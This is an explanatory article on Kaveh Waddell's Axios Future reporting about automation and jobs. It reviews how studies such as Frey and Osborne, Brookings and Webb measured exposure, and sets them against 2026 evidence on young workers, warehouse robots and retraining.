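# Kaveh Waddell's Axios reporting on automation, AI and work

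## Who is Kaveh Waddell, and what was Axios Future?

Kaveh Waddell is a San Francisco journalist who covered artificial intelligence and robotics for Axios, a US news company, in 2018 and 2019. Much of that coverage ran in Axios Future, an email newsletter on technology, work and society, and he often wrote about how automation would affect people's jobs. Automation means using machines or software for tasks that people did before, with or without AI. Waddell was writing about three years before ChatGPT, when the debate still centered on factory robots, cashierless stores and self-driving cars.

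Waddell began his career in Washington. According to the John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships' *JSK names U.S. journalism fellows for 2023-2024*, he covered technology policy for National Journal and then privacy and technology for The Atlantic, where he focused on how surveillance harms marginalized groups. The Atlantic's masthead from his time there lists him as an associate editor. He later spent a year freelancing in Beirut, where he wrote about a secret effort to map graves from Lebanon's civil war and about the few people who cycle in a city built for cars. At Axios he returned to surveillance, reporting on employers who monitor their staff.

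Axios was publishing Waddell by June 24, 2018, when "A brave new world: Can robots be sued?" appeared in Axios' *Sunday's top stories* (2018). Three weeks later, another newsletter, Axios Login (2018), drew on his reporting about American companies and universities whose AI work in China might help the Chinese military. On August 12, editor Steve LeVine announced in Axios Future (2018) that Waddell would cover AI, robotics and their effects on people and politics for the newsletter.

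He probably left around the end of 2019. The latest story on his author page, Axios' *Kaveh Waddell* (2019), is "A threat to American AI talent", from December 17, 2019. By then he had the Saturday slot of Axios Future, but his name does not appear in the Saturday edition for January 11, 2020.

He then became an investigative journalist at Consumer Reports, where his data-driven investigation of how Amazon warehouses affect surrounding neighborhoods was a finalist for the Livingston Award in 2022. He spent 2023–24 at Stanford on what WAN-IFRA's *Kaveh Waddell* describes as a journalism and "Human-Centered AI" fellowship. He and another fellow, Patrick Swanson, then founded Verso, a consulting lab that helps newsrooms, nonprofits and businesses use AI. On its website, Verso credits him with having "launched the AI beat at Axios", which is fair if "beat" means a reporter's full-time assignment,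 though the newsletter had covered AI from the start.

### How the newsletter worked

LeVine left the business site Quartz in 2017 to run Axios's coverage of the future of work. He told Talking Biz News that the weekly newsletter and its daily companion would start with the science of AI and robots and follow them "into the cratering of jobs and incomes". So he had a fairly firm idea of where the story led before the first edition went out. That helps explain which studies appeared at the top of the page, though it doesn't make the reporting wrong.

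The newsletter grew quickly from one edition a week to two and then, from September 3, 2018, to five. For the expansion, LeVine brought in Waddell and Erica Pandey, who moved from covering China on the Axios newsdesk to writing about e-commerce. The three shared the work for a year. On August 23, 2019, LeVine wrote his last edition of Axios Future (2019) and handed it to the other two. He joined the publishing site Medium as editor at large, as Thompson (2019) reported in *Steve LeVine joins Medium*. Under Waddell and Pandey, the newsletter went back to two days a week because, LeVine said, readers had overwhelmingly asked for less. A midweek edition of Axios Future from October 30, 2019 introduces Waddell as "Future's Saturday author". The newsletter continued after Waddell left, and Bryan Walsh was writing it twice a week before he departed in 2021, according to Ahmed (2021) in *Axios correspondent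 Walsh departs*.

Because each email could include several writers, it is easy to credit the wrong person. On weekdays, Waddell's items include "Kaveh writes" or a similar phrase, often at the end of a sentence. An item that named no writer was normally by whoever wrote that day's edition, usually LeVine until August 2019. LeVine wrote several of the newsletter's best-known pieces on automation and jobs.

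A typical edition of Axios Future had five numbered items, starting with "1 big thing" and ending with a light one, such as cockroaches as a model for fast robots. A word count and reading time appeared above them (934 words and four minutes on July 19, 2019). Short labels divided each item. "Why it matters" introduced the stakes, "The other side" an opponent, and "The bottom line" a closing sentence or two.

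Waddell's item of July 15, 2019, in a special edition of Axios Future (2019) on automation, gives a sense of what fits in about 220 words. He argued that politicians who fear automation at home embrace it when the subject is competition with China, and that this could speed up automation and end in a popular backlash. He connected the claim to President Trump's trade war and included two opposing views. Vivek Wadhwa, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, foresaw the backlash, while Robert Atkinson, a think-tank founder at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wanted more automation, sooner. The item serves a reader with five minutes rather well because it presents a real disagreement between named people. To fill "The other side", the writer more or less had to find the second of them.

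The stories had no room to explain the working behind their claims. Wadhwa spoke of "huge numbers of jobs" without giving a figure, and Waddell had no space to press him for one. Axios also didn't explain the source of the most famous number in the debate, a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were vulnerable to automation. It led with that estimate on July 15 and again on August 23 without telling readers how it had been calculated. In August, LeVine wrongly called it a "landmark forecast".

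### Automating a task and losing a job

In August 2018, during his first weeks on the beat, Waddell nearly collided with a food-delivery robot while walking back from a meeting in Berkeley. He told Axios readers how the service worked. A person drove the robot to the neighborhood, where it collected meals from restaurants. Someone then put it into a self-driving tricycle, which carried it most of the way to the customer, and the robot rolled the last stretch itself. Machines had taken over part of a courier's job and people still did the rest, but nobody could tell from those steps how many couriers would be out of work.

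Economists call the first quantity exposure: how much of the work in a job a technology could do or change. Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine or program does its work. Suppose an insurance office employs ten clerks, who each spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week typing in claims. If software can do the typing, the clerks' exposure is 40%. Once the office adopts the software, it needs 240 hours of human work a week instead of 400. If nothing else changes, six clerks can do that work and four lose their jobs. But if cheaper processing lets the insurer cut its prices and win two-thirds more business, all ten clerks will be as busy as before. Or the manager might keep everyone and use the spare hours to check for fraud. Exposure is 40% in all three cases, but displacement ranges from zero to four jobs.

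Jobs do change in this way without disappearing. In October 2019, in an edition that Waddell did not write, Axios reported on a study of 715 occupations by the Markle Foundation, a nonprofit. Between 2008 and 2018, the digital skills needed by retail salespeople rose by 22%, and those needed by personal health care aides rose by 189%. About 4.5 million Americans still worked as retail salespeople and 2.2 million as personal health care aides. According to the report, individual workers could lose such jobs for lack of training even while the jobs themselves survived.

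### Where the 47% came from

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the estimate in *The Future of Employment*. They began with a US government database that describes the tasks and skills in each occupation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers then picked 70 occupations they felt confident about and marked each one as fully automatable or not, assuming plenty of data and the technology foreseeable at the time. They based these marks on expert opinion, without testing machines on the jobs.

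Next, Frey and Osborne chose nine characteristics from the database that represented things computers did badly, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They used a statistical program to find how these characteristics related to the experts' labels for the 70 occupations, and then to estimate the probability that each of the study's 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and these accounted for 47% of US employment.

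The total depends heavily on the threshold. An occupation with a million workers adds all of them to the total if it scores 0.71 or 0.99, and none if it scores 0.69. The 47% is therefore not the expected share of jobs lost. Frey and Osborne suggested that the jobs could be automatable within perhaps a decade or two, but they also wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many would actually be automated. That would depend on wages, regulation and employers' choices. They measured exposure, in the insurance sense, for whole occupations at a time.

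That last choice drew the most damaging objection, which is that people with the same job title do different tasks, and many do some that are hard to automate. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the analysis for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using a survey of individual workers about their own tasks. Keeping the 70% threshold, they found about 9% of US jobs above it. The gap between 9% and 47%, the figure Axios Future's readers usually saw, comes mostly from measuring individual workers' tasks rather than whole occupations, which is a reason to be wary of either number on its own.

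### Had automation already removed more work than it created?

Unlike Frey and Osborne, who asked what machines could do in the future, Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University asked what machines had already done. LeVine, not Waddell, wrote the newsletter's main piece on their findings, *The problem with automation*.

They argue that automation takes tasks away from workers, but that in the past new technology also created tasks only people could do. The assembly line, for example, needed engineers, machinists and financiers as well as line workers. In their account, the two effects roughly balanced in the United States for some decades after the Second World War, but since the 1980s automation has removed tasks faster and technology has created new ones more slowly. They say this has led to stagnant wages, more inequality and a smaller share of national income for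 labor.

Productivity has also been weak, though one might expect so much automation to have raised it. Acemoglu and Restrepo blame what they call "so-so automation". If a worker costs $20 an hour, a machine that does the job for $5 replaces the worker but saves so much that prices can fall, and customers can spend the savings on other things, which other people must make. A machine that does the job for $19 replaces the same worker but saves almost nothing. On this view, a mediocre machine is worse for workers than a brilliant one. Acemoglu does not think the outcome is fixed. "It's about choices," he told LeVine, since firms and governments can also invest in technology that helps workers do more.

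LeVine presented this as undercutting a "flood" of corporate and think-tank studies that had played down the danger. He quoted two economists besides Acemoglu, both of whom took the papers seriously, but nobody who had worked on the studies being challenged. His summary, that automation had destroyed more jobs than it created, is easy to misread, because the number of Americans in work rose by tens of millions over the same decades. The claim is only about automation's own effect, and the damage would show up in pay as much as in the number of jobs.

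One of the optimists' replies was that, by 2019, unemployment had been at or below 4% for more than a year and wages had grown faster than inflation since 2015, which is hard to reconcile with machines eliminating work. LeVine granted this in his farewell edition but answered that much of the slack was hidden among part-timers and gig workers who wanted full-time jobs, citing a 2018 paper by the economists David Bell and David Blanchflower. His answer is reasonable, though hidden slack could have causes other than robots.

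In Waddell's item, Atkinson said the US would face a crisis unless it raised productivity "up to 2.5 or 3%", and that the way to do that was to automate faster and better. He and Acemoglu agree that productivity has disappointed, but Atkinson wants more automation, while Acemoglu thinks the country has been buying the wrong kind. Atkinson's call for better automation could resolve much of their disagreement if the machines really were better.

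The oldest reply is that every earlier wave of machines ended with more jobs and higher pay. Frey responded to it in his 2019 book, *The Technology Trap*, which Axios made the subject of its July special. He accepts that the Industrial Revolution eventually raised living standards. But between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain's textile industry rose by 46% while wages rose by 12%, and factory owners hired children because they were cheaper. Profits and labor's share of income began to grow together only around 1840, after most of the craftsmen whom the machines had replaced were dead.

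## Which jobs, workers and places did he report as exposed?

In the lead item of Axios Future on January 24, 2019, Waddell and Pandey wrote about where the jobs at risk from automation were. Most of the argument over automation in 2018 had been about how many jobs were at risk. LeVine was in Davos and had left the two in charge of Axios Future for two days.

Waddell and Pandey wrote that the Midwestern counties hurt most by earlier upheavals in the job market would suffer most again. Their figures came from a Brookings Institution report. Indiana and Kentucky had the highest share of jobs at risk, at 29%, followed by South Dakota, Arkansas and Iowa at 28%. New York and Maryland had the lowest, at 20%, with Massachusetts, Connecticut and New Mexico just above them. Waddell and Pandey noted that the top five states had all voted for Donald Trump in 2016 and the bottom five for Hillary Clinton.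 Some counties had a far higher share at risk than any state, including Jerauld County, South Dakota, at 53% and Scott County, Mississippi, at 48%.

"Midwestern" was a little imprecise, since Kentucky, Arkansas and Mississippi are in the South. Brookings called a group of 19 states the "Heartland".

Three outsiders commented. Roy Bahat, who runs the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, said it was at least as important to ask which places automation would hit as which jobs. Marina Gorbis of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group, expected the new wave to reach high- and low-paid work as well as the middle-income jobs that computers had already thinned out. Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, predicted "not mass unemployment but mass redeployment". Chui's institute had supplied the scores behind the numbers, so he was not an independent check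 on them, and the item didn't mention the connection.

### What Brookings measured

McKinsey had scored more than 800 occupations from 0% to 100% by the share of their present tasks that machines could do with technology already demonstrated. In *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) combined those scores with data on how many people did each job in each place. They called exposure "high" when the score was above 70%. About a quarter of American jobs, 36 million in 2016, were in these occupations.

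The newsletter reported this as a quarter of jobs having "a high chance of being wiped out by automation". "Chance" is wrong because the Brookings 70% is a share of tasks. It is easy to confuse with Frey and Osborne's 70%, which was the probability that machines could do a whole occupation. Muro and colleagues wrote that their figures described "what is possible—not what is likely", called them an upper bound, and said they could not tell what any score meant for future employment or pay.

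Delivery drivers, for example, scored 78%. Suppose a depot has 50 of them, each working 40 hours a week, and 78% of their tasks takes up 78% of their time. Machines could then do 1,560 of the depot's 2,000 weekly hours, leaving 440, enough for 11 drivers. The depot could cut the other 39 only if it bought all the machines, delivered no more parcels than before, and combined the remaining work into full-time jobs. Combining the work might not be possible. If what remains is carrying parcels from the van to the door, someone has to be there at every stop, and the depot may need all 50 people even if the vans drive themselves. Brookings would count all 50 as highly exposed, and Axios's wording would lead a reader to expect all 50 to lose their jobs.

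The Brookings estimate that a quarter of jobs are highly exposed depends on the cut-off, as Frey and Osborne's total does. Muro and colleagues admitted that their 70% cut-off was "mostly arbitrary" and that their own tests suggested one between 75% and 85%. At 80%, delivery drivers would no longer count as highly exposed.

The gap between states also depends on the measure. Waddell and Pandey's newsletter used the report's count of jobs above the cut-off, by which Indiana had nearly 50% more than New York, relative to its size. The report also gives the average share of tasks that machines could do, which varied less, at 48.7% in Indiana and 42.4% in New York. Muro and colleagues called the range between states "relatively narrow" and put the Heartland at 47%, against 45% for the rest of the country.

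Bahat's point holds up better for towns than for states. In small industrial areas such as Kokomo, Indiana, the average reached as high as 55%, while in Washington, D.C., it was 39%. But the McKinsey scores were national, so a machinist had the same score everywhere, and places differed only because of their mix of jobs. That mix is closely related to education. Fewer than a quarter of adults in Kentucky and Arkansas had a bachelor's degree, compared with more than 38% in Massachusetts, Maryland and Connecticut. Education also divided voters in 2016, which could explain much of the match between automation and the election results.

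Exposure also varied greatly with workers' schooling and pay. On average, machines could do 55% of the tasks in occupations that didn't need a bachelor's degree and 24% in those that did. The lowest-paid jobs were the most exposed, with food preparation and serving at 81%, while business and financial jobs were at 14%. Gorbis had said that machines might encroach on waiting tables and caring for the elderly. The food-service figure is consistent with what she said about waiting tables, but home health aides were at only 11%.

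The newsletter left out the results by age and race. Workers aged 16 to 24 had an average exposure of 49%, mainly because so many of them prepared or served food. Average exposure was 47% for Hispanic workers, 44% for Black workers and 40% for white workers.

It also left out most of the report's reassurance. The United States had gained 54 million jobs between 1980 and 2016 while computers spread through the economy, and Muro and colleagues expected the next wave to have a muted effect on total employment too. They called the national picture "significant but less than dire". They were hardly complacent: the earlier wave had emptied out the middle of the pay scale, as Waddell and Pandey correctly reported, and they wanted much more help for the people and towns affected. Chui's quote gave readers some sense of this balance. Axios kept the quote when it later republished the piece, but under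 a starker headline: *Where automation will wipe out the most jobs in the U.S.*

### Looking for signs in the present

On September 17, 2018, Waddell reported in Axios Future on LinkedIn figures comparing hiring in each profession with all job postings on the site over five years. Recruiters, human resources workers and real estate agents were doing well, while administrative assistants, accountants and customer-service representatives were in decline. He took this as an early sign of "AI-driven automation", with demand rising for people skills and falling for routine work.

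Journalists and editors, Waddell's own trade, were also on the list of shrinking jobs. He attributed the decline to the news business's failure to find a way to make money online, rather than to robots.

It is a good caveat, and he could have applied it to the whole list. Recruiters and estate agents do well when employers are hiring and people are buying houses, as they were in those years. Accountants could slip down the ranking because other fields grew faster. AI is an unlikely cause of a trend that began around 2013. The economist Michael Webb wrote in 2019 that firms had not yet adopted AI widely enough for anyone to study its effect on employment. Ordinary software is a more plausible explanation for the assistants, but LinkedIn's numbers aren't enough to separate it from the other explanations.

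*What the future of work looks like today*, published on November 23, 2019, has no byline, but it ran in one of Waddell's Saturday editions of Axios Future. It covered *Worker Voices*, in which Kinder and Lenhart (2019) interviewed 40 workers in retail, fast food and administration for the think tank New America. They chose these workers because the public debate was mostly about men in factories, while technology in these jobs would affect women most, especially Black and Latina women.

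A 29-year-old fast-food worker said the restaurant "used to have three cashiers" and now had computers and one cashier. Cordelia Cooper, a grocery cashier, said a new checkout system "hurt the body" and that nobody had asked the staff how it was working. Naomi, 27, managed an apartment complex where new personnel software let one person do the work. "They could get rid of me," she said. Waddell quoted Molly Kinder as saying at the launch event that many of the workers had no say in changes that affected them so personally.

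The forty interviews revealed that the new checkout was painful to use and that Naomi felt her fate was in someone else's hands, details that an exposure score like McKinsey's figure for cashiers doesn't include. They also showed how cashier positions can disappear without an announcement, as at a restaurant that had two fewer people at its counter. But they don't establish how many restaurants have done the same, or whether the two cashiers lost their jobs or moved to the kitchen.

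Waddell's summary went a bit further than that, saying the report "found" such work the most likely to be upended by technology. Interviews with people in one group of jobs can't show how those jobs rank against others. He needed a study like the Brookings one from January for that. Brookings had just published another, with a very different ranking.

### Cooks or programmers?

The new Brookings study, *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), came out on November 20, three days before Waddell's item. It found that better-paid and better-educated workers were the most exposed. Axios covered it in *AI is coming for white-collar workers*, which is not by Waddell, though it is close to his beat. That morning's edition of another newsletter, Axios AM (2019), credits Erica Pandey and Kim Hart. The newsletter uses the phrase "poised to take over" for AI's effect on white-collar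 jobs, while the article on the website uses "deeply alter", which is closer to what Brookings found.

The exposure scores came from Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who had devised a method that didn't rely on experts' opinions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) collected patents with terms such as "neural network" in their titles or abstracts. A program then extracted each verb and its object from the titles, so that "Method for diagnosing diseases" became the pair "diagnose, disease".

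He did the same with a government database of what people do in each occupation. One of a doctor's tasks, for example, is to interpret tests to diagnose a patient's condition, which gives the pair "diagnose, condition". If 0.1% of the pairs in AI patents resemble that one, the pair scores 0.001. The occupation's score is the average for all its pairs, with more weight on the more important tasks. A job therefore scores high if many AI patents cover the kinds of things its workers do.

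Webb ran the procedure separately for three technologies. Robots matched low-wage jobs best, ordinary software matched middle-wage jobs, and AI matched high-wage ones.

On the Brookings team's AI scale, zero is the average occupation and one unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely occupations differ. Market research analysts scored 3.03, computer programmers 1.96 and restaurant cooks −1.37. The order had been the reverse in January, when programmers were at 38% and food preparation workers at 91%. Workers with a bachelor's degree averaged 0.21 and those with only a high school diploma 0.04, a smaller gap than the headlines suggested.

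Both rankings can be right because they cover different technologies. A kitchen job involves repeated physical work in a predictable place, which suits a robot or an ordering kiosk. Machine learning finds patterns and makes predictions, which is much of what an analyst does. McKinsey's experts combined robots, software and some AI in a single score, and the established technologies dominated it. Webb's AI score excluded robots and software. The workers in Waddell's item faced kiosks, self-checkouts and office software, so they belong with the January results. He and his Axios colleagues named almost opposite groups of workers in the same week because their articles were about different technologies.

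Neither study could show who would lose a job. Muro and colleagues wrote that exposure meant some effect, good or bad. Webb's method also depends on patents from before 2019, when AI mostly classified and predicted things. Web developers scored −0.07 for exposure, about average, which looks odd now that AI writes so much code.

### Who has been affected by 2026?

The best evidence on workers comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of their work large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three.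 For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed jobs had about 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the other jobs.

They found no such gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss across the economy. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people, without dismissing more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, and employment is flat or rising where they use it as an aid.

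This fits the November 2019 study better than the January one, since the affected jobs are desk jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson had told Pandey and Hart in 2019 that machine learning would disrupt high-skilled work. The January study did score young workers as the most exposed age group, but because of their jobs in restaurant kitchens. Nobody in Axios's coverage of either report predicted that a 45-year-old programmer would be fine while a 23-year-old couldn't get hired. Customer service, one of the shrinking occupations Waddell listed in 2018, has become a standard example of young workers' employment diverging from that of older colleagues. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, charts this divergence in a policy brief.

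Economists still dispute how much of this is due to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google had blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate increases. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it began before ChatGPT, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. The age pattern and the link to how people use AI make it hard to explain the gap only by factors like a general hiring slump, though education could explain more of the gap than the headline number suggests.

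For places, there is a forecast but much less evidence of what has happened. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, an index published in March 2026 by researchers at Digital Planet at Tufts University, gives a median estimate of 9.3 million jobs lost to AI within two to five years, with a range from 2.7 to 19.5 million. The state pattern is nearly the reverse of the January 2019 map. Massachusetts and Maryland, two of Waddell and Pandey's five safest states, are now among the most vulnerable, and Mississippi is among the least.

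| | Muro and colleagues, January 2019: tasks machines could do | Digital Planet, March 2026: expected job losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accommodation and food services | 73%, the highest of 20 industries | 0.6%, the lowest of 20 industries |
| Information industry | 35% | 18.3%, the highest of 20 industries |
| Kokomo, Indiana | As high as 55% | Among the lowest of any city |
| San Jose, California | 40%, among the lowest of the large metro areas | The highest of any major metro area |

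The columns measure different things, so their percentages aren't comparable, but the order changes strikingly. Part of the change comes from how the Tufts team built the index. They started with records of what people ask the AI systems Claude and Microsoft Copilot to do. They assumed that AI had already automated 25% of the most vulnerable tasks, then moved every task a fixed distance along an S-shaped growth curve. A task that was 1% automated moves to 60%, and one that was 10% automated moves to 94%. Digital Planet concedes in its methodology that this distance doesn't correspond to a set number of years, so "two to five years" looks like a guess.

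The researchers also reduced the predicted losses in physical jobs and left out any new jobs that AI might create. Few cooks or machinists ask a chatbot to do their work, so restaurants and factory towns were bound to look safe. If a Kokomo factory replaced its assembly workers with robots next year, the index would not have predicted those job losses.

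## How fast did he expect change, and could retraining keep up?

In a September 2018 Axios Future piece about LinkedIn's hiring figures, Waddell described "early shudders" of AI-driven automation but placed the real upheaval "years down the road", without saying how many. He was more cautious than the Tufts researchers, whose method couldn't support the dates they gave for job losses.

The lead story in the same edition, which Waddell did not write, was bolder. It covered a report by the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting, on how large companies in 20 economies divided work between people and machines. Machines did 29% of the work in 2017, and the Forum expected them to do 42% by 2022 and 52% by 2025. Axios had written earlier that month that AI's effects would come slowly until the late 2020s, but it now wrote that with automation in general, "we are already there".

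### Why accurate systems fail at work

Waddell explained his caution most fully in the October 26, 2019 issue of Axios Future. Its lead item was about why AI systems that do well in the lab often disappoint the businesses that buy them.

Researchers judged their systems mainly by accuracy, he wrote, and accuracy leaves a lot out. A program that reads 99% of parcel labels correctly still gets 500 wrong each day at a depot handling 50,000, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of labels it misreads. If nearly all the errors are on handwritten labels, the depot can send those to a person, but if the errors are scattered at random, staff may have to check every label, and the program saves little work.

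Waddell listed several other drawbacks. People have to label the examples from which a system learns. The system may make a serious mistake when given something new, or work worse for some groups of people, as facial recognition did for darker faces. An attacker may be able to trick it, and its users may be unable to find out why it made a decision. Andrew Ng, who had run AI operations at Google and Baidu, told him that the model was "just a tiny piece of the machine learning product". Ng said another problem was that the world changes after a company installs the system.

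Waddell next reported on how much better vision would help robots. LDV Capital, a venture firm that invests in visual technology, predicted an upheaval in factories and warehouses, and its partner Evan Nisselson thought better machine vision could take industry 85% or 90% of the way to lucrative automation. Gary Marcus, co-founder of the robotics company Robust.ai, said robots would also have to interpret what they saw. Avideh Zakhor, who studies computer vision at Berkeley, similarly said that engineers had not managed to give robots the "physics models in our heads" that usually let people guess how to put down an unfamiliar object so that it stays upright.

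Nisselson and Marcus each had a financial stake in the answer, which Waddell left readers to infer from the affiliations he gave. He also added his own caveat that Nisselson's estimate depended on how much variability companies could remove from the places where robots worked.

The same reasoning led him to expect that people would go on doing manual work that varies from day to day, such as plumbing and construction, "for some time". This is hard to reconcile with his January story with Pandey, which relayed Marina Gorbis's warning about waiting tables and caring for the elderly. Both jobs vary constantly, so by his October argument they should be among the last to be automated. He didn't mention the conflict. *Workforce in motion*, a 2026 McKinsey Global Institute forecast by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, is closer to his October view. It projects that much of the coming job growth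 will be in health care and construction.

### What warehouse robots can do in 2026

Robots have done best where the work is most uniform. Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). Amazon has a million robots, but the technology news site btw.media reports that most of them move shelves or packages around buildings organized for that purpose.

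Loose products are harder. *Stow* (2025) analyzed 100,000 attempts by a robot to put items into fabric bins in a large e-commerce warehouse. The robot usually succeeded when the bin had free space for the item, but less often when it had to move things already there, a difficulty close to the one Zakhor described. In a trial, Amazon's picking robot, Vulcan, succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts to extract an item. But btw.media points out that it extracted only 71.5% of the items assigned to it, because that total includes requests that the system put off or failed to carry out for other reasons.

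MS Direct, a Swiss logistics company, is a good counterexample. Its robot picks products without any training on them and paid for itself in nine months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026). If other warehouses get the same result, the barrier Marcus described will matter much less than he thought.

Wear and tear is a more mundane obstacle that nobody in Waddell's item mentioned. Lü (2026) reports in *仓库里的机器人工友AI比重提升了，但还无法连续上夜班* what an executive at a Chinese robotics company said at a logistics trade fair in autumn 2026: some robots now feed parcels onto a sorting line at about human speed but may fail after six hours. Most customers are still running trials. The American logistics company GXO is at a similar stage and plans to roll out up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years if its trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation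 News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Warehouses can need fewer people long before robots can do everything in them. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis that found an average of 670 employees per Amazon facility, the lowest in 16 years. Waddell's point about variability explains a good deal of this, since Amazon could redesign its buildings instead of waiting for robots with common sense.

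### Should automation go faster?

In Waddell's July 2019 item on competition with China, Vivek Wadhwa foresaw a backlash that would depend partly on timing. He thought the losses could catch everybody by surprise if they came "in the coming decade or two". Robert Atkinson feared that America would lose market share to its competitors if it was slow.

Atkinson has had the investment he wanted, but not yet the productivity gains. Companies around the world will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited by the Fortune journalist Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Lichtenberg thinks AI still looks more like a spending boom than a productivity revolution.

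### The price of retraining

In January 2019, Waddell and Pandey's answer to displacement was reskilling, or training workers for different work when machines take over their tasks. In their story, Michael Chui predicted that "mass redeployment" would be the big challenge of "the next few years". Four months earlier, in the September edition, he had called it a challenge for "the next several decades". Neither story noted the difference, though it matters a great deal to anyone planning a training program.

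Pandey and Waddell closed with a World Economic Forum estimate that reskilling 1.4 million displaced workers would cost close to $34 billion. That works out to about $24,300 each. The Forum's own figure, in excerpts published by Job Market Monitor (2019), is $24,800 per worker, and the difference is due to rounding.

The 1.4 million is far smaller than the 36 million American jobs, a quarter of the total, that the story above it described as at high risk, because the two figures measure different things. Brookings measured exposure, while the 1.4 million came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which forecasts how many people each occupation will employ. If machines could do 80% of the tasks in an occupation with a million workers, that occupation is above Brookings's 70% cut-off and adds a million to the 36 million. If the Bureau expects the same occupation to employ 950,000 people ten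 years later, it adds 50,000 to the 1.4 million, and if the Bureau expects growth, it adds nothing.

Readers of the January story could not have known this. But two days earlier, LeVine had warned in Axios Future that 1.4 million was a fraction of other forecasts. Saadia Zahidi of the Forum told him that the cost of retraining would rise in proportion if the larger forecasts were right. Retraining 36 million people would cost almost $900 billion.

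The World Economic Forum later put the number of American jobs displaced between 2007 and 2018 at nearly 2.6 million, which suggests that 1.4 million was low but much closer than 36 million. Ramírez and colleagues now estimate that 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupation over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

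Waddell and Pandey left out the more important part of the Forum's report, which is who would pay. According to the World Economic Forum's *Who Pays for the Reskilling Revolution?* (2019), companies could profitably retrain 25% of the 1.4 million workers, or 45% if they worked together. Government could retrain 77% and get its money back through higher tax revenue and lower welfare costs. For another 18%, or 252,000 people, retraining would cost government more than it returned, and the last 5% had no route to a better-paid job with similar skills.

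The Forum estimated that companies could justify retraining about 25% of the workers, at 14% of the total cost, or $4.7 billion. LeVine's item mistakenly reported the 25% as a share of the cost. The companies' share comes to about $13,400 for each person they would retrain, little more than half the average, so the Forum expected business to take the cheapest cases. Companies had also been selective in its 2018 survey, in which two-thirds planned to retrain only their most skilled staff.

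### Does retraining raise pay?

The Forum's calculations assume that people earn more after training, since government recovers its money only if they do. The evidence for this is mixed. All4Ed's *Credentials appendix February 2026* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 study of non-degree credentials by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group. According to the summary, about one in three credentials has meaningful value when entry to a new field and later career moves are counted as well as pay, but only about one in nine does on pay alone.

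Well-designed programs can do much better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that train low-wage workers for a particular industry and found that the programs raised earnings by between a tenth and a third. But these programs screen applicants and give participants a lot of support, so it's hard to know whether they would work as well for a laid-off 50-year-old clerk who hadn't applied.

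Redeployment also depends on which jobs displaced workers find. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported Goldman Sachs's finding that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that the new job is often exposed to AI too. Workers aged 35 and over suffer most. Experienced workers as a group have kept their jobs, so this problem affects a minority of them.

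Waddell's own reporting on preparation was about children. For the same January edition, he visited his old high school, Lakeside, a private school in Seattle that Bill Gates and Paul Allen had also attended. Its teachers had asked 23 local businesses, agencies and nonprofits how they hired, and came back from the visits convinced that employers wanted more than technical ability. The principal, Bernie Noe, called the non-technical skills "the one thing a computer can't do". He wanted students to work on problems that might have no answer, and was ready to drop whole subjects to make room for them.

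The piece is likable, and Waddell was open about his connection. But a school that gave laptops to fifth graders was an unlikely place to find the people automation threatened in 2019. Noe was partly right about employers. Ramírez and colleagues find that demand for adaptability has grown fivefold since 2022, though demand for skill with AI has grown elevenfold. The sophomores Waddell interviewed are now about 23. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures, it has become much harder for people that age to get into occupations exposed to AI.

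### Were "jobs of the future" any safer?

Workers who retrain need jobs to move into. The consulting firm Cognizant published a quarterly index of US demand for 50 occupations it called "jobs of the future", from robotics engineer to career counselor. In January 2019 LeVine reported in Axios Future that the index had risen 68% in a year. He granted that comparing it with the whole labor market was "not entirely fair", but presented the rise as a sign that future-oriented skills were taking off.

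Waddell looked at the same index in October and was less impressed. It had flattened and then recovered along with overall hiring that year, and the two had mostly moved together since diverging in early 2017. He concluded that "there might not be some special magic in these jobs" and thought they might disappear in a recession. Ben Pring, who had devised the index, expected employers to focus even more on hiring for them then.

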